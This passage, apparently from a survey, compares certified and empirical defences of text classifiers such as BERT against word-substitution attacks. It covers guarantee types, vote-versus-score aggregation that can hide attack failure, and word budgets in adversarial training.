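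Guarantees for the same number of edits can also cover very different numbers of altered texts, because CERT-ED allows more kinds of edit. The researchers therefore compared how many altered texts each guarantee covers. At the same accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED's guarantee covered up to 10 billion times as many.

*CluCERT* extends masking to large language models. It first shortens the text to the words that a language model ranks as most important. It then fills the masked positions with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The guarantee is computed for the shortened text, and a change to the original could alter which words are kept, so CluCERT's guarantees are not directly comparable with RanMASK's. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search rankers.

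### Guarantees with no word limit

Earlier certificates limited which substitutes an attacker could use instead of how many words it could change. Jia and colleagues gave each word a list of permitted synonyms and let the attacker change every word in the text. As Zeng and colleagues explain, this method encloses each word's synonyms in a region of the embedding space and calculates bounds on the classifier's output over those regions. The bounds become looser as they pass through the network, so the method is hard to use on a model as large as BERT. *SAFER* (2020) avoids these loose bounds by substituting random synonyms and needs only the model's outputs, so it works on BERT.

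A guarantee of this kind proves that m*(x), the smallest sufficient change, is infinite for one list of synonyms, but it does not cover substitutes outside that list. RanMASK proves that m*(x) is above d for every possible list. The synonym guarantee resembles the pixel budget in image research, which allows a small change to every pixel. RanMASK's guarantee resembles a word budget, since it limits how many words change but allows any replacement for them. A defence could do well on one guarantee and badly on the other, so ranking defences by a single certified accuracy would be misleading.

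### Defences that hide the scores

Zeng and colleagues found a further problem with attack-based comparisons of defences in their own results. A defence that classifies many copies can add up their scores or count their votes. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, which was 5.6% for BERT without a defence.

| Defence | Scores added up | Votes counted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
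| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 47.3% | 51.9% |

Counting votes made two of the defences look far stronger. TextFooler ranks words by how much the score moves, but changing one word may not affect any votes, which leaves the attack with no score changes to guide its search. A guarantee is impossible with 5% of the words hidden, so the 68.6% mostly reflects a failed search and is weak evidence about m*(x). Zeng and colleagues recommend adding up the scores instead when testing a defence.

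### Word budgets in adversarial training

Adversarial training also needs a budget for how far to alter the training texts. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023), which is not specific to text, notes that such training can overfit to one degree of perturbation. A classifier trained on small changes might then do well in a test with the same limit but fail on larger changes. A success curve would reveal this problem, which a test at only the training budget would miss.

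There is little direct evidence on which training budget is best for text. Ebrahimi and colleagues, Yoo and Qi, and Xu and colleagues trained with the different budgets described earlier, but they also used different models, attacks and datasets, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the budget. None of them trained otherwise identical classifiers with several word budgets and tested each one at several limits.

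Lv and colleagues retrained BERT on MR with texts from BufferSearch and then attacked it with BufferSearch again.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Words changed | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Queries | 63.0 | 81.6 |

The attack's success rate fell from about 96% to 84%. The average share of changed words rose even though the attack failed on more texts, which would normally lower the average by removing some of the harder texts. At least some texts therefore needed more changes, or the search had become less efficient. The paper doesn't state a word budget for the training texts. It also used the same attack for training and testing, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against because doing so is likely to overestimate robustness.
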